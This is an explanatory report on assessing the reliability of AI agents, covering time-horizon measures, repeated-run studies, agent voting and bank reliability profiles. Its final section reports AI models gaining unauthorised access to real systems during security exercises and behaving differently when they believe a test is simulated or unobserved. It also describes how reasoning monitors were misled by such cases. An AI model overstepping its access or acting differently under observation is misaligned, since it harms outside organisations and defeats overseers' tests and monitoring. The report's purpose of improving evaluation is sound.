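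Real agents fall between the two patterns. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore pass all eight attempts on about a third of these tasks, whereas an agent with a 50% chance on every task would do so on only 0.4%. But METR normally runs each task six times, which is too few to show that an agent would always succeed or always fail on it. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 53% chance of passing six times in a row.

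### Why a time horizon does not measure reliability

METR uses these tasks for its best-known measure, the time horizon. It first estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then fits a curve to an agent's results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

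Time horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Their November update adds much longer tasks and shows some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. These results are strong evidence of growing capability, but an agent given tasks as long as its 50% horizon would still probably fail about half of them.

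METR also reports horizons at 80% success, but not at 99%. It explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The fitted curve cannot fill the gap. With $t$ for the human time and $h$ for the 50% horizon, it has the form

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, which makes $\beta$ = 0.86. If the same curve held for tasks of every length, the agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about 3 minutes, and 99.99% of the time on tasks that take a person less than a second.

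There is good reason to doubt that the curve holds so far from the middle. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily only outside that range. Estimates at higher success rates are also more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but their 80% horizons changed more and generally fell for recent models.

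The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If the 3-minute horizon in the example doubled every four months, it would reach an hour in about 17 months, when the agent would still fail one in 100 hour-long tasks.

The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

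A horizon also applies only to the kind of work on which it was measured. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models interpret images poorly. The November tests included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

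Everyday work may be harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task agents can complete with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the estimates from a general capability index instead of measuring them, and critics replied that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but the gap is large enough that an assessor should test an agent on the work it is intended to do.

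### What repeated tests across models have found

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency, robustness and predictability separately in 15 models. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 τ-bench tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked agents how confident they were in their finished work.

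| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low for all models |
| Same way of working | Agents chose similar kinds of action but often in a different order |
| Same cost | Computing use varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness to tool errors and changed formats | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | Very different between models, with modest gains in the newest |
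| Confidence that matches the average success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Generally better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |

The last two rows have different practical uses. If the refund agent succeeds on 80% of requests and always reports 80% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average, but an operator can't use it to decide which refunds to check. For the agent to pass doubtful cases to a person, it needs the property in the last row, which has improved less consistently.

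For a task with an observed success rate of $\hat p$, the consistency score is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. When a better model raises the success rate on a task from zero to one half, the true score for that task drops from 1 to 0. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason: larger models have more ways to solve a task. Calculating the score from only five runs can also bias it upward. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2.

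Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. A language model judged the violations, which adds its own errors. The sample is also too small to estimate the rate of rare harm well. Even if a model committed no serious violation on 26 randomly chosen tasks, it could commit one on up to 11% of such tasks (at 95% confidence). The study tested only one setup of tools and instructions per benchmark, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

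For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the properties to assess. If the refund agent pays a customer twice, its record should show whether it noticed the error and reversed the second payment. A score based only on the final reply would not reflect this.

### Whether several agents are more reliable than one

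Some developers have several agents do the same task and take a majority vote. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much this helps, using test results for each agent, the mix of demands, and the rule that combines the answers. An operator can collect or state all of these.

The method first divides demands into types and estimates each agent's failure probability for each type. It repeats the estimate with many prior assumptions and keeps the whole range of results. The mix of demands is also uncertain. If a log of $M$ demands contains $m$ of one type, the method puts that type's share between $m/(M+s)$ and $(m+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ is the weight of the prior. With 10 such demands in a log of 50 and $s = 2$, the share is between 19% and 23%.

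A Bayesian network, a diagram of events and their probabilities, then combines the agents' failures. If $v$ is the chance that the voting step itself fails and $\Phi$ the chance that at least two of three agents fail, the system fails with probability

$$p_{\text{system}}=v+(1-v)\,\Phi$$

Adding agents can reduce $\Phi$ but never $v$. The method can also account for failures with a shared cause, such as a misleading instruction that all three agents receive.

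The case study examined a program that extracts hazard statements from official web pages about chemicals. Three models read the pages for nine substances ten times each. All three were right every time on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The table lists the failures on the other seven, followed by the estimated failure probability for a mix in which 80% of the substances are of this harder type.

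| Configuration | Failures | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three agents | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, from its observed results | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting was much better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. GPT-5-mini never failed, so the other two could outvote it only by failing together. If their failures were independent, this would happen in 0.101 × 0.429 = 4.3% of runs, or about three of the 70, but it never did. The single wrong vote occurred after a server error removed one agent's answer, so the remaining two had to agree, and one of them had left out a statement. A voting step that failed on 5% of demands would remove most of voting's advantage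 over the second-best model.

The evidence is thin because the same substances recur. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three. GPT-5-mini's perfect record covers only nine different substances, and even if these were a random sample, the model could still fail on up to 28% of others. Having so little evidence is also a reason to use voting, since an operator may choose the wrong model. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that adding agents can make a claim easier to defend without necessarily making the system more reliable.

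### Claims that expire

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for claims about a deployed agent in banking, where agents now draft credit assessments and sort fraud alerts. A Profile describes one deployment, including its model version, instructions, tools and access rights. A model deployed once with read-only access and once with permission to move money would need two Profiles.

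Each Profile contains a bounded claim that states how independently the agent works, where it may work, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. In one example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes to a bank's internal software. It may not merge or release those changes, and a person has to approve every merge. The claim lapses after one month or after any material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first.

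Invalidation rules list the changes that cancel the claim and those that require only some new tests. Adding a more dangerous type of action, removing a critical control, or updating the model in a way that could alter the tested behaviour normally cancels the claim. These rules work only if the operator knows that something has changed. In the chemical study, for example, Tunctürk and colleagues called two commercial models by general names that did not specify a dated version, so the provider could have replaced either model under the same name.

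The evidence for a claim can have three levels. At the lowest, the bank only compiles its own documents and settings. At the middle level, the bank also tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. A claim is rated at the level of its weakest part, so independent tests of the permitted actions cannot make up for untested controls.

Hsu and colleagues also want evidence that human approval works. If reviewers accept every proposal within seconds, the agent counts as more independent than its settings indicate. A bank can test its reviewers by planting harmless but wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers catch 59 out of 59, the bank can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of errors like these. If one in ten of the agent's proposals contains such an error, reviewers would then miss at most one error per 200 proposals.

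The format makes a claim precise and easy to disprove, but it does not set a failure probability. One condition for the coding agent is that it attempts no catastrophic action during testing. After 100 runs without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The draft leaves open how many runs to require, so an assessor should add a numerical limit on that rate and the number of runs needed to support it.

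### Agents that reason about whether a test is real

All of this evidence depends on an agent behaving in a test as it would in use. Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 cast doubt on this. During security exercises, several of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The exercises were presented as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

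Based on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic first explained that they had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. It later judged that explanation too strong. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to say the surroundings were real.

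Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model mention possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An assessor therefore cannot rely on an agent's stated view of its situation, and should compare its actions under different evidence. A single good outcome is also weak evidence of reliability. Another model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but continued in most reruns.

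Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when the question assured it that no outside observer would see the reply. This is direct evidence that apparent observation can affect what a model reports, although it concerns the model's answers after the event, not its actions at the time.

A simple calculation shows how test awareness can distort a failure rate. Let $a$ be the share of test episodes that the agent treats as tests, $p_1$ its failure probability in those episodes and $p_2$ its failure probability in the others. The trial measures

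$$a\,p_1+(1-a)\,p_2$$

Suppose the refund agent treats 90% of trial episodes as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails in one of every 1,000 episodes that it treats as real. The trial will measure one failure in 10,000 episodes, a tenth of the rate in use. If the agent instead takes more risks when nothing seems to be at stake, and fails in 1% of the episodes it treats as tests, the trial will measure a failure rate of 0.91%, about nine times the rate in use. The incidents suggest that an agent may also mistake a real situation for a test, which is a further danger.

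Anthropic's replications show how hard it is to measure an agent's reliability. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The improvement is encouraging, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how often they would do the same to a real system.

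Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution. An assessor of the refund agent could build similar cases, such as a request that policy forbids the agent to complete, and vary only the clues that suggest a test. If the share of improper refunds changes with the clues, ordinary trial results do not reliably predict how the agent will treat real customers.

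A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can be misled in the same way. Anthropic found that one set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they occurred caught such behaviour reliably. For the refund agent, checking the payment itself is therefore safer than checking the agent's explanation. Before every trial, the shop should also confirm that test accounts cannot reach real money.
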